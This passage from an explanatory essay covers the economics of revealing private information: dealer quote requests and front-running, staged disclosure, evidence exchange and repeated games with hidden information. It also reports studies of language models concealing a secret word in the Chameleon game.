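| How did you share the profits of your last food project? | 70% | 20% | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| How would you move frozen fish between these two ports in May? | 90% | 60% | 2.58 | 0.31 |

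The most precise question is the best test, but it is the worst one to ask because it tells an exploiter the most about what matters to the asker. She can hide the part that matters among others that don't. If she asks about fish, flowers and vaccines on several routes, an exploiter learns much less, though she has to pretend to care about all the answers.

### Asking dealers for a price

Professional investors face this problem every day. Many bonds and derivatives trade over the counter, which means investors trade directly with dealers instead of on an exchange. An investor who wants to buy asks several dealers for quotes and accepts the best one. The losing dealers now know that a large purchase is coming and can buy first, pushing up the price. This is called front-running.

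Baldauf and Mollner (2024), in *Competition and Information Leakage*, model how many dealers an investor should ask for a quote. Asking one more dealer increases competition, and he may be a natural counterparty, such as someone who already wants to sell what she wants to buy. But if he doesn't win the trade, he could front-run her. This can explain why investors ask only some of the dealers available to them. Baldauf and Mollner also find that the investor should hide the direction of her trade by asking for a two-sided quote, which gives both a price for buying and a price for selling.

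Suppose a trader who asks n dealers pays the winner a margin of 12/n and loses 1.5 to front-running by each losing dealer. Her total cost is 12 with one dealer, 7.5 with two, 7 with three and 7.5 with four, so she should ask three. If she hides whether she wants to buy or sell, the losers have to guess which way to trade. If this cuts the cost per loser to 0.5, she should ask five, and her total cost falls to 4.4.

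Stock trading provides evidence that such leakage is expensive. Brokers split large orders into small pieces and may send some to electronic trading firms, apparently to avoid exchange fees. *The Cost of Exposing Large Institutional Orders to Electronic Liquidity Providers* reports that these pieces traded at better prices but the whole order cost more, so a broker who judged each piece separately would have thought the practice saved money. The firms seemed to detect the large order behind the pieces very quickly. For comparison, the study used orders from investors who forbid their brokers to use these firms, which supports the view that exposing the orders caused the higher cost.

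ETF Stream's *BlackRock information leakage impacts best execution when trading ETFs in Europe* describes a case published by the asset manager BlackRock. A client who wanted to buy €78 million of a fund sent the order to several trading firms, and the trade cost 0.73%, or about €570,000. BlackRock blames leakage, but a single case doesn't show what the trade would have cost if the client had asked only one firm.

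### How many dealers investors ask

In *Swap trading after Dodd-Frank*, Riggs, Onur and colleagues (2020) studied every request, reply and trade in May 2016 on two platforms for index credit default swaps, which insure against defaults in a basket of companies. Customers who requested quotes sent their requests to only about four dealers on average, although they could have asked more. In more than 60% of customer activity, customers instead responded to a single dealer's streaming quote.

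Customers with larger orders sent requests to fewer dealers, about half a dealer fewer for an extra $22 million. This fits the leakage explanation, since a front-runner can gain more from a larger order. Dealers also replied less often when they had more rivals, answering about 90% of requests sent to three to five dealers and about 80% of those sent to more than five.

The number of dealers a customer asked had no significant effect on what the trade cost. The number may still matter, because if each customer chooses the number that suits her order, the orders sent to many dealers will be those that leak the least information, and comparing orders will miss the effect. Trading costs were also very low, at about 0.002 percentage points for the safer indices, so there was little room to reduce them.

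Customers trading American corporate bonds ask far more dealers for quotes. *Click or Call?* (Hendershott and Madhavan, 2012) compared electronic requests with trading by telephone. According to Riggs and colleagues' summary of the results, customers typically sent electronic requests to 25 or more dealers, and between 10% and 30% of those dealers usually replied. Trading costs were lower with electronic requests, but customers used them more for bonds that were easy to trade anyway.

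Customers may also ask few dealers for reasons other than leakage. Riggs and colleagues point to long-standing relationships and a "winner's curse". When a customer is selling, the highest bidder is probably the dealer with the smallest stock, so by winning he learns that the others already hold plenty and will pay little if he tries to resell some of what he bought. This news is worse the more rivals he has beaten, so dealers bid more cautiously or don't reply when the customer asks more of them.

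*Less Is More* (Yueshen and Zou, 2023) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on private information. A dealer has to make an effort to be ready with a good quote, and he makes less effort if many others are competing for the same trade. For instance, if two dealers are each ready 80% of the time, the customer gets a quote 96% of the time. If ten dealers are each ready only 20% of the time, she gets one 89% of the time.

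This explanation works only if dealers can see how many rivals they have, as they could on the platforms that Riggs and colleagues studied. If a platform hid the number, customers who worried only about effort would ask every dealer, while those who feared front-running would still ask few. This would help separate the two explanations, which make the same prediction in the existing data.

Dealers also worry about leaking information. Gardner and Huh (2024), in *Information Friction in OTC Interdealer Markets*, find that large dealers in American corporate bonds tend to trade with other dealers through brokers to limit this leakage.

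### Asking before telling

The holder can also use a counterpart's answers to decide what to tell him. Candogan and Strack (2021) study this in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents*. In their model, a designer commits in advance to a disclosure rule, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did, but the people who receive the information have private types. The best rule asks each of them for his type and then privately recommends an action to him.

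In their example, two firms each decide whether to produce 0, 1 or 2 units of a good. Each firm's unit cost is either 4 or 6, and only that firm knows which. A mediator knows how strong demand will be, asks the firms for their costs, and tells each how much to produce. A firm could lie about its cost, ignore the recommendation, or do both, so the mediator's rule must make it better for each firm to report its cost truthfully and follow the recommendation.

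Candogan and Strack prove that a fairly simple rule is always among the best. For each combination of reported types, it divides the possible levels of demand into groups and makes the same recommendations throughout each group. For any two groups, either they cover separate ranges or one lies inside a gap in the other.

They also measure how much the designer can lose by telling every type the same thing. With a single receiver and n types, her payoff can fall as low as 1/n of the best possible payoff, so she could lose half of it with two types and nine-tenths with ten. The loss in a particular case may be much smaller.

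Earlier work that Candogan and Strack cite found that when the receiver has only two possible actions, the designer loses nothing by not questioning him first. For example, if the holder wants to persuade a counterpart who can only join a project or refuse, one well-chosen description of the project works as well as descriptions adapted to his answers. If he can also choose how much money to put in, asking him first may help. These results don't account for what he might learn from the holder's questions.

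### Signs that a test has failed

One sign of a problem is that nearly everybody accepts the bond. If the holder's bond works and her prior is right, about three counterparts in ten should accept it. If eight of the first ten accept, something is probably wrong, since that many would accept by chance less than once in 500 times. There may be more partners than she thought, or exploiters may be accepting because they underestimate how often she detects exploitation.

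She can find out which explanation is right by raising the bond. If exploiters think she detects only half of misuse, they expect to gain 1 with a bond of 10 but lose 1.5 with a bond of 15. The increase costs a partner only 0.25 more. If acceptances drop sharply, most of those who left were exploiters, and the earlier bond was too small.

A test can also drive away the people it should find, because good counterparts often have other offers. Suppose the holder uses a long questionnaire that takes time and effort worth 2 to each person who answers, and that half of all partners have another project worth 9 to them. Those partners leave, because they would get only 10 − 2 = 8 from working with her. Exploiters who expect to pass half the time stay, because 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 is better than nothing. Partners now make up only 18% of those who answer. If all the remaining partners and half of the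 exploiters pass, a counterpart who passes has a 0.3 chance of being a partner, the same as before the test. If every partner had stayed, the chance would have been 0.46, and she could have shared the plan.

People who refuse a test and leave don't appear in the tester's results, so she has to count refusals as well as failures. It helps to ask people why they declined, particularly those with good reputations.

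Finally, word of a question may spread. Exploiters then prepare the right answers, and the test no longer separates them from partners. The holder may notice that unconnected people give oddly similar answers, or that a stranger already knows what she is looking for. An investor may see the price move against her after she asks for quotes but before she trades.

If she changes a harmless detail for each person she asks, such as the month or the port, she may be able to tell who passed the question on. She should be careful about telling each person that nobody else knows. *Good Clients Gets Better Pricing* (Szalay, 2023) analysed more than a million requests for quotes and found that clients who secretly asked several dealers, while telling each it was the only one, got worse prices in the long run.

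## Exchanging information in stages

The holder doesn't have to show her whole plan at once. She can show part of it, wait, and show the rest only if the counterpart leaves the first part alone. Suppose the first instalment exposes 1 of the 6 she could lose. Half of all exploiters use it straight away, and she notices and stops. The other half wait and later take everything. Her expected payoff is

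0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6) = 3 − 2.45 = 0.55

compared with −1.2 for showing everything at once and 0 for silence. A counterpart who leaves the first part alone has a 0.46 chance of being a partner, so she is right to go on.

She must notice the misuse, though. If she spots only 60% of it, 40% of the hasty exploiters receive the rest of the plan. Her payoff falls to 3 − 0.7 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6) = −0.15, so she again does better by staying silent.

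### Exploiters who wait

An exploiter has little reason to reveal himself for a gain of 1 when he could have 6 by waiting. Suppose he values a gain that comes one stage later at δ times its size, where δ is between 0 and 1 and measures his patience. Waiting for the whole plan is then worth 6δ to him today, so he takes an instalment x only if x exceeds 6δ. Only exploiters with δ below 1/6 take an instalment of 1, because they need money urgently or doubt that a second instalment will come.

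Tiny first steps therefore don't expose patient exploiters. If all exploiters have the same δ, the smallest instalment that does is just above 6δ. All of them take it, so her payoff is 3 − 0.7 × 6δ = 3 − 4.2δ, which is positive only if δ is below about 0.71.

| Exploiters' patience (δ) | Cheapest instalment that works | Holder's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.06 |
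| 0.9 | 5.4 | −0.78 |

More stages help. An exploiter won't wait for the next instalment if it raises the total exposed by less than a factor of 1/δ. If δ is 0.9, the holder could expose a total of 3.94, then 4.37, 4.86, 5.4 and finally 6. Every exploiter would take the first instalment, and the holder's payoff would be about 0.24.

These figures assume that she doesn't mind waiting. If the 10 she gets from a partner loses value at the same rate, her payoff with two stages is 3δ − 4.2δ = −1.2δ, which is negative however impatient everyone is, and adding stages doesn't change the sign. When all exploiters are alike, instalments help only a holder who is more patient than they are. A bond against misuse doesn't depend on the exploiter's impatience in this way.

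### Raising the stakes slowly

Economists have studied the same problem in long relationships where the two sides can choose how much is at stake. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who set the stakes together. Each can betray the other, and neither knows the other's type. They start with low stakes. According to *Starting Small and Commitment*, good types in this kind of partnership can cooperate however pessimistic the two sides are at first.

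Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, worked out a version in which only one side has a secret type. In each period a principal sets the stakes between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, each earns an amount equal to the stakes. If he betrays her, he gets x times the stakes, she loses c times the stakes, and the relationship ends. Only the agent knows x.

In their illustrations, both sides value the next period about 0.905 times as much as the present one, so cooperating forever at full stakes is worth about 10.5. About 38% of agents are good types, who would gain less than 10.5 by betraying the other side at full stakes, while bad types would gain between 11.5 and 30.

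An agent is indifferent between betraying now and betraying one period later if the stakes grow by a factor of (x − 1)/(0.905x). This is growth of about 0.9% per period for the mildest bad type and about 6.8% for the worst. If the principal starts the stakes at about 0.77 and raises them by 0.9% each period, every bad type betrays her in the first period. If she starts them at about 0.15 and raises them by 6.8% each period, every bad type waits until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30.

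The faster schedule isn't always worse for her, since bad types earn money for her until they betray. If she loses more from a betrayal than any bad type gains, she wants the betrayals at the start. If she loses less than even the mildest bad type gains, she prefers them late.

She may also be unable to stick to either schedule. Under the slow schedule, only a good type would cooperate in the first period, so after seeing an agent cooperate she would want to go straight to full stakes. A bad type who foresees this will cooperate once and then betray her at full stakes. Under the fast schedule, she would want to put off the last increase as period 30 approaches, because she knows what will happen then.

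Hua and Watson therefore looked for equilibria that the principal would never want to revise in these ways. In these equilibria the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum, whatever the mix of types. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that types separate faster in the equilibria that are best for the partners than in the one that Watson's renegotiation test selects.

The holder of the plan faces the same temptation. If her first instalment is large enough that every exploiter would take advantage of it, a counterpart who leaves it alone must be a partner, and she has no reason to delay the rest. But if exploiters expect her to show the rest at once, they lose almost nothing by waiting (δ is close to 1), so none of them takes advantage of the first instalment.

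The principal also has an advantage over the holder because she earns money in every period, even at low stakes. This is why she can profit from starting small even if she is no more patient than the agent. Part of a plan earns nothing by itself, so the holder might do better to begin with a small project that makes money, such as one shipment on one route, than with the opening pages of the plan.

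Laboratory results support starting small. In experiments that Hua and Watson summarise, people who could choose the stakes in a two-round prisoner's dilemma started low to cooperate. In a group game with several rounds, cooperation was associated with gradually rising stakes. In a third experiment, people who were very uncertain about their partners built trust when they could start low. However, the stakes in these games were payoffs, and a player who starts by revealing a small part of a secret can't take back what the other side has learned.

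### When both sides have something to show

The holder can ask for something in return for each instalment. Dziuda and Gradwohl (2013), in *Achieving Cooperation under Privacy Concerns*, studied two players who each hold evidence, such as a proof, a recipe or a computer program, that a joint project needs. A player is viable if its evidence is sound and complete, and unviable otherwise. Each player is viable with probability p and knows only its own type.

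The players take turns revealing as much of their evidence as they like. They can hold evidence back, but they can't fake it or withdraw it. An unviable player's evidence breaks down at some point that only he knows, as when a proof has a mistake on the seventh of its ten pages. Once he has shown evidence past that point, the other player knows he is unviable. F(N) is the probability that an unviable player's evidence has broken down by the time he has shown a share N of it.

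If both players are viable and show everything, each gets v from the project. A viable player loses h(N) by showing a share N of his evidence, where h(1) = 1, and gains g(N) from seeing a share N of another viable player's evidence. An unviable player's evidence is worthless, so he loses nothing by showing it, but he gains from what he sees.

In equilibrium, either two viable players always complete the project or viable players reveal nothing. This is because someone has to reveal last. If no project will follow, that player loses by revealing her information and gets nothing in return, so she keeps quiet and the exchange never starts.

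If pv is greater than 1, any schedule of turns can work, because a player who departs from it looks unviable and the other stops. Schedules then differ only in how much viable players expose to unviable ones. If N₁, N₂ and so on are the shares that the player speaking at each turn has shown so far, the two players' combined exposure is

Σ [F(Nₜ₊₁) − F(Nₜ₋₁)] × h(Nₜ).

At turn t+1, the other player goes from a share Nₜ₋₁ to a share Nₜ₊₁. If his evidence breaks down at that turn, the speaker at turn t loses h(Nₜ).

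If one player shows everything first, the combined exposure is 1. She risks all of her evidence, and the other player risks nothing, because he knows her type before he shows anything. If she instead shows half, he shows everything, and she then shows the rest, the exposure is h(½) + 1 − F(½). She risks her first half, and he risks everything if she is unviable and her first half didn't reveal it.

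Gradual exchange is therefore better if some opening portion of the evidence does a smaller share of the harm than the share of unviable players it catches. Suppose the first half of the evidence catches half of unviable players but does only a quarter of the harm, because a rival can do little with an incomplete recipe. The exposure falls from 1 to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If the first half did 70% of the harm, the exposure would rise to 1.2, and it would be better for one player to show everything first. Dziuda and Gradwohl prove that showing everything first is best whenever every opening portion does a larger share of the harm than of the detection.

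The table gives the lowest possible exposure for each number of turns in the first case, where F(N) = N and h(N) = N².

| Number of turns | Combined exposure |
|---|---|
| 2 (one player shows everything first) | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 0.67 |

Most of the gain comes from the first extra turn. In the best four-turn schedule, the successive disclosure levels are one third, two thirds, full and full. By direct calculation, the harm at stake grows with each step, from 1/9 to 3/9 to 5/9, whereas Dziuda and Gradwohl's general rule about step size implies that it shrinks in this case.

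The comparison adds up the losses of the two viable players, so it doesn't show who should go first when one of them must bear the whole risk. It also leaves out what unviable players gain. If every loss to a viable player were an equal gain to an unviable one, the total across all players would be the same under any schedule, and staging would only protect viable players at the expense of unviable ones.

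This kind of exchange avoids the problem of patient exploiters, because waiting doesn't help an unviable player, who lacks something he would have to show. But it catches only people who are unable to contribute. An exploiter who is good at the work can show flawless evidence of his own and still take the plan.

### Trading secrets of equal value

A player who could exploit others' evidence may still hesitate to share his own if it is worth protecting. Dziuda and Gradwohl contrast two situations. When criminals swap incriminating stories to plan a crime, an undercover officer who joins in has no real secrets to lose. When two firms discuss a merger, either can suffer if the other uses what it learned, whether or not the merger would have worked.

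Once unviable players also have something to lose, it is never best for one side to show everything first. The players can arrange the turns so that an unviable player always gives up at least as much as he can expect to receive. Suppose p is 0.3 and the receiver gains as much from any piece of evidence as the owner loses by showing it. In a schedule with four turns, the first player shows evidence worth 0.23, the second shows evidence worth 0.77, and then each shows the rest of his evidence.

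An unviable first player would give up 0.23 for a 0.3 chance of receiving 0.77, and that chance is worth 0.23. An unviable second player who has seen the first 0.23 would give up 0.77 to receive the remaining 0.77. Neither has any reason to take part. A viable first player therefore risks 0.23 instead of 1, and a viable second player risks nothing. With 20 turns, the first step falls to about 0.03.

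The project has to be valuable enough to keep viable players in the exchange. After the second turn, the first player has received 0.77 and given up 0.23, so she could leave with a net gain of 0.54. She stays only if the project is worth at least that much to her. With more turns, she is never that far ahead, so a less valuable project is enough to keep her in the exchange.

Delay is a problem here too. If each turn takes time, splitting the exchange into more turns is worthwhile only up to a point. Once two players know that both are viable, they want to finish at once, and if unviable players foresee this, small early steps no longer deter them. An expert whom both sides trusted could read all the evidence, but Dziuda and Gradwohl doubt that anyone with enough expertise to judge it would be disinterested.

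### Which facts to show first

If the players can choose the order, Dziuda and Gradwohl advise starting with evidence that unviable players are unlikely to have and that does little harm if it leaks. In *To reveal or not to reveal*, Augenblick and Bodoh-Creed (2018) model two players who want to find out whether their types match, where each type is a set of traits. If they don't match, each player incurs a penalty that depends on how accurately the other can guess her type. In this model, the best order for revealing traits depends on how sensitive each trait is, and rarity makes no difference.

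The result about rarity is surprising because revealing a rare trait identifies its owner more precisely. But it also turns away more of the people who don't match, before they can learn anything else. These effects cancel in a simplified example. Suppose 10% of people share one trait and 50% share another, independently. When a player reveals a trait, her partner's estimate of the probability that she has it rises to 100%, from 10% for the rare trait or 50% for the common one. The penalty is proportional to this change, so it is 0.9 for the rare trait and 0.5 for the common one.

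If she reveals the rare trait first, she loses 0.9 whenever the partner lacks at least one of the traits, which happens 95% of the time. She also loses 0.5 in the 5% of cases where he shares the rare trait but not the common one. Her expected loss is 0.855 + 0.025 = 0.88. If she reveals the common trait first, she loses 0.5 in the same 95% of cases, and also 0.9 in the 45% where he shares only the common trait. Her expected loss is again 0.475 + 0.405 = 0.88.

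If the rare trait is twice as sensitive, her loss is about 1.74 when she starts with it and about 1.29 when she starts with the common trait. She should then leave the rare trait until last.

The cancellation depends on a penalty that grows with how much the partner learns. If leaking either trait did a fixed harm of 1, the average harm would be 1.0 when starting with the rare trait and 1.4 when starting with the common one. The harm to the holder depends more on what an exploiter can do with a detail than on how surprising he finds it. Among equally harmful details, she should therefore start with the one that the fewest exploiters could match.

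Comparing this model with their own work, Dziuda and Gradwohl point out that one player reveals traits and the other in effect only confirms whether his match. The holder can use such a sequence if she can check the confirmations. Otherwise, an exploiter could say "me too" to every trait and see the whole plan.

### A group with one outsider

Exchanging information in stages becomes harder when several people know a secret, can't identify one another, and know that an outsider is among them. This happens in the Chameleon game, where every player but one knows a secret word. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* analyses the game mathematically and tests language models in it.

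In the study's version, all the players see a list of possible words, and the insiders also know which one is the secret. The players speak in random order, and each gives a one-word clue after hearing the earlier clues. They then vote on who the chameleon is. If they accuse the wrong player, the chameleon wins. If they find him, he gets one guess at the word and wins if he is right.

With four players and 16 words, insiders can win 23% of games without using their secret, by giving clues that reveal nothing and always accusing whoever spoke first. They are right one time in four, and the chameleon then guesses the word wrong 15 times in 16.

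Insiders who stay close to this approach can't do much better. The study measures how much the probabilities of the clues differ between any two secret words, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the secret word has no effect on the clues. If the divergence is at most 0.1 for every pair of words, the insiders win at most about 31% of games, because they can't tell who the chameleon is.

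Very informative clues fail for the opposite reason, because the chameleon learns the word even when the group catches him. The study measures how much the clues for two words differ on a scale from 0, if they are identical, to 2, if no clue could fit both. If the clues for every pair of words differ by at least 1.9, the insiders win fewer than 1% of games with four players. With a minimum difference of 1.5, the upper limit is a weak 64% for four players, but it drops to about 0.1% for eight because every extra clue helps the chameleon.

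These limits apply to players who ignore what others have said. The study also gives a strategy in which players use the earlier clues to rule out a few words per turn. Suppose there are four players and 15 words, and the insiders have agreed on a code for naming groups of words. The first speaker names 12 words that include the secret. The next names nine of those 12, and the others cut the list to six and then three. An insider chooses at random among the groups that contain the secret, so every word still on the list is equally likely to be the secret.

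The chameleon has to drop three words without knowing which are safe. His chance of dropping the secret is 1/5 if he speaks first and 1/2 if he speaks last. If he drops it, the insiders who have yet to speak notice and say nothing more, and everyone votes for him. He then knows only that the secret is one of the three words he dropped, so he has a 1/3 chance of guessing it. If nobody makes a mistake, the insiders vote for the first speaker.

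The insiders win about 35% of games this way, compared with 23% for uninformative clues. Each turn reveals a little information and makes the next speaker prove that he knows the word, much as Dziuda and Gradwohl's players prove that they are viable. The advantage over uninformative clues grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of players. It depends on an agreement made in advance, which strangers don't usually have.

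### How the language models played

The study ran 100 games for each pairing of models, with four players and 16 words. The table shows games in which the same model played every role. The last row gives the results of the empty strategy.

| Players | Chameleon identified | Insiders won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 4% |
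| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 11% |
| Clues that say nothing | 25% | 23% |

GPT-5 insiders found the chameleon in 64 games, and the chameleon then guessed the word in all 64. All the models would have won more games by ignoring their secret.

When GPT-4.1 played, the first insider's clue alone let the chameleon guess the word about 85% of the time, and all the clues together raised this to about 95%. This is roughly the reverse of ruling out a few words per turn, because the players revealed nearly everything with the first clue, when they knew least about the other players.

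Larger groups did worse. With Llama 3.1 70B, insiders won 14% of games with three players, 6% with four and 3% with eight.

Telling the models to be cryptic helped little: Llama's insiders won 7% of games with this instruction and 6% without it. Changing the model's internal activations in a direction associated with concealment worked better. The share of caught Llama chameleons who guessed the word fell from 86% to 48%, and the insiders won 11% of games. But they also caught the chameleon in only 21% of games, down from 44%, so they still did worse than players who give uninformative clues.

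### Later tests

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested some of them on writing a single clue. A model sees a list of up to 12 words and the secret, and writes a clue of one to five words. An ally who knows the secret has to pick out this clue from five decoys, and a chameleon has to guess the secret from the clue. Other language models play the ally and the chameleon. If the secret is "hat", for example, "rabbit" is a good clue, because someone who knows the word will think of a magician.

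The table gives some of the results on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The combined score is higher for clues that the ally recognises and the chameleon can't use.

| Source of the clue | Ally recognises it | Chameleon guesses the word | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| A synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
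| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 |

The newer models from the largest companies scored below both a much smaller model and a clue that only rewords the category's name. Their lead in general ability evidently didn't carry over to this task.

The gap between models and people is probably smaller than it looks. Three people wrote a clue for each word, and Avsian and Heck counted only the best of the three. The instructions also told the models that their clue should "strongly hint at the secret word" and asked them to think about what sets the word apart from the others. The instructions for people asked them to show that they knew the word without revealing it too directly. Some of the models' leakage may therefore come from following instructions.

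A model can also keep the word out of its clue and give it away later. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play a version in which the players discuss their suspicions before voting. Most of the models were small, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o were the strongest. Five of the ten sometimes gave the secret word as their clue. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but they named the word during the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini players hinted at "rugby" with words such as "scrum" and "ruck", and then one of them explained what the clues had in common. Caught chameleons guessed the word in 63% of the games where someone had named it and 15% of the games where nobody had.

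The prompt contained no warning to the insiders that the chameleon could read their messages, although the rules listed him among the players in the discussion. A warning might have prevented some of these slips. But players who accuse someone usually have to give a reason, and the reason depends on the secret. The holder of the plan also risks revealing it if she tells a counterpart which of his answers made her reject him.

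## Acting on private knowledge without revealing it

The holder earns nothing from her plan until somebody carries it out, and her rivals can watch. If she ships frozen fish to the same port every May, they can copy that part without seeing the plan. Each time she uses what she knows, she gives them evidence about it, so she has to decide how often to do so.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the basic theory of this problem in the 1960s, in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They studied two players with opposed interests who play the same game repeatedly. One knows a fact that stays the same throughout. The other does not know it but sees every move she makes. He learns the payoffs only at the end, because they would reveal the fact.

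### Two payoff tables

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, work through a simple example. A fair draw picks one of two payoff tables, and only the informed player learns which. In each round she plays Top or Bottom while her opponent plays Left or Right, and they divide 10 points. This is her share:

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
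| First table, she plays Top | 10 | 0 |
| First table, she plays Bottom | 0 | 0 |
| Second table, she plays Top | 0 | 0 |
| Second table, she plays Bottom | 0 | 10 |

She can score only by playing Top under the first table and only by playing Bottom under the second. An opponent who knew which table applied would play Right under the first and Left under the second, so she would never score.

In a single round she should make the scoring move. Her opponent has to guess, so she gets 5 on average. If she does the same in a longer game, he learns from her first move which table applies, and she gets nothing afterwards, so she averages 5/n over n rounds. If she ignores her knowledge and tosses a coin in every round, he learns nothing and she averages 2.5.

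She does better by tossing a coin until the last round and using her knowledge then, when he can no longer react. This gives her (n − 1) × 2.5 + 5 in total, or 2.5(n + 1)/n per round.

| Rounds | Used from the start | Never used | Saved for the last round | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
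| 5 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.07 |

With four or more rounds, she can score slightly more by revealing a little of what she knows before the end. In the first of four rounds, she should make the scoring move with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2, which raises her expected score in that round from 2.5 to about 2.86. Her opponent then thinks one table is slightly more likely than the other, but this change in belief is too small to reduce the 10 points she can expect from the other three rounds.

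### When the game goes on for a long time

Let p be the probability that the uninformed player assigns to the first table, and let u(p) be the payoff per round that the informed player can guarantee if she ignores her knowledge. Aumann and Maschler found that in a very long game, her average payoff per round is the value at the prior of the concave envelope of u, the same construction that gives a sender's best disclosure in Bayesian persuasion. She can achieve this by revealing just enough at the start to move her opponent's belief to a point where the envelope touches u, then revealing nothing more.

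Any further use of her knowledge changes his belief again, so she can't benefit from it indefinitely. Her total payoff over N rounds exceeds N times the long-run average by at most a constant times √N (*On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*, 2015). If the game becomes 100 times longer, the limit on her extra payoff per round falls to a tenth.

In the example, u(p) = 10p(1 − p). This curve is concave, so it is its own envelope, and in the long run she can do no better than the 2.5 she gets by never using her knowledge. Jacquemet and Koessler compare this game with two others in which the best policy is different.

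In the full-use game, she gets 4 or 6 for the move that fits the table, depending on what her opponent does, and nothing for the other move. Even an opponent who knows the table can't hold her below 4, so she should use her knowledge in every round. This gives her 5 in the first round and 4 in each later one, while hiding it would give her 2.5 a round.

In the partial-use game, the opponent has a third move, Centre. Whatever she plays, Left gives her 9 under the first table and 3 under the second, while Centre gives her 3 under the first and 9 under the second. Right gives her 6 if her move fits the table and 0 if it doesn't. An opponent who knows the table can hold her to 3 by playing Centre under the first table and Left under the second. An opponent who learns nothing can also hold her to an average of 3 by playing Right if her moves fit the table only half the time.

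She can get 4.5 by choosing the fitting move with probability 3/4 before the first round and repeating whichever move she picks to the end. If her opponent sees Top, he gives the first table a probability of 3/4. His expected loss is then 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 if he plays Right, 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5 if he plays Centre, and 7.5 if he plays Left.

| Game | One round | Long run, used openly | Long run, never used | Long run, best policy |
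|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Full use | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Partial use | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

A player can tell which kind of game she is in by asking how much she would still get if the other side knew everything. She should use her plan openly if rivals who understood it could take only a little of her profit, for instance because she has the only cold store in the port.

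These results assume that the hidden fact never changes. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) studies games in which it can change between rounds, so what the opponent has learned goes out of date. The informed player may want to keep the opponent's belief out of a certain range, like the one between 1/4 and 3/4 in the partial-use game. Whenever his belief drifts into that range, she reveals just enough to move it to one end or the other.

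The results also assume that only one side has a secret. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) notes that if both sides have secrets, an endless game may have no value. In that case, the most one player can guarantee herself is less than the least the other can hold her to, so the theory doesn't determine how much her knowledge is worth. Aumann and Maschler measured payoffs by their long-run average, and *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) studies the one-sided case with other long-run measures.

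### How people played these games

Jacquemet and Koessler tested all three games on volunteers in Strasbourg in 2007. Each pair played one kind of game 20 times, four times at each length from one to five rounds, and kept the same roles throughout. The no-use game had 33 pairs, the full-use game 12 and the partial-use game 11. Other pairs played the no-use game with neither side knowing the table, which shows what the informed players would have earned without their knowledge.

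| Rounds in the no-use game | Theory | Informed players | Same role without the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.62 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.53 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 2.65 | 2.10 |

The information was worth 2.4 points per round in the shortest game and about 0.5 in the longest, and it never lowered average earnings. The five-round result is the least certain. Informed players earned significantly more than the uninformed group, but that group earned less than the 2.5 it could have secured by tossing coins, and the informed players' 2.65 was not significantly higher than 2.5.

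Payoffs in the other two games were also close to the theoretical predictions. With five rounds, informed players averaged 4.21 in the full-use game (predicted 4.20) and 4.75 in the partial-use game (predicted 4.50). In the full-use game, they made the move that fit their private knowledge at least 94% of the time. In the partial-use game, they made it in roughly three-quarters of the rounds before the last, in line with the theory.

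They were much worse at hiding it. In the no-use game, they should have made the scoring move about half the time until the last round. In the two-round version, they made it 89% of the time in the first round. In the five-round version, they made it 58%, 71%, 74%, 85% and 98% of the time in successive rounds. They were more careful when there was more to lose, but they still revealed the table well before the end.

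This lost them fewer points than it might have, because their opponents didn't fully trust the moves they saw. Opponents took 8.5 of the 10 available points in the next round when every earlier move had pointed to the true table, and only 3.8 when every earlier move had pointed to the wrong one. Such misleading runs were fairly rare (159, against 741 truthful ones), but the informed players who produced them did well.

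The working paper reports that the value of information matched the theory in most instances. The published version (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2013) reports more cautiously that the value did not always match the theory. Both versions report that the value was never negative.

An earlier paper, *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games* (Feltovich, 2000), reports an experiment with two-stage games that, according to Jacquemet and Koessler, included this no-use game. Informed players used their information too much and earned unexpectedly little. Nash equilibrium described players' behaviour poorly. Two kinds of learning model described it better: one in which players repeat whatever has paid off, and one in which they respond to what opponents have tended to do.

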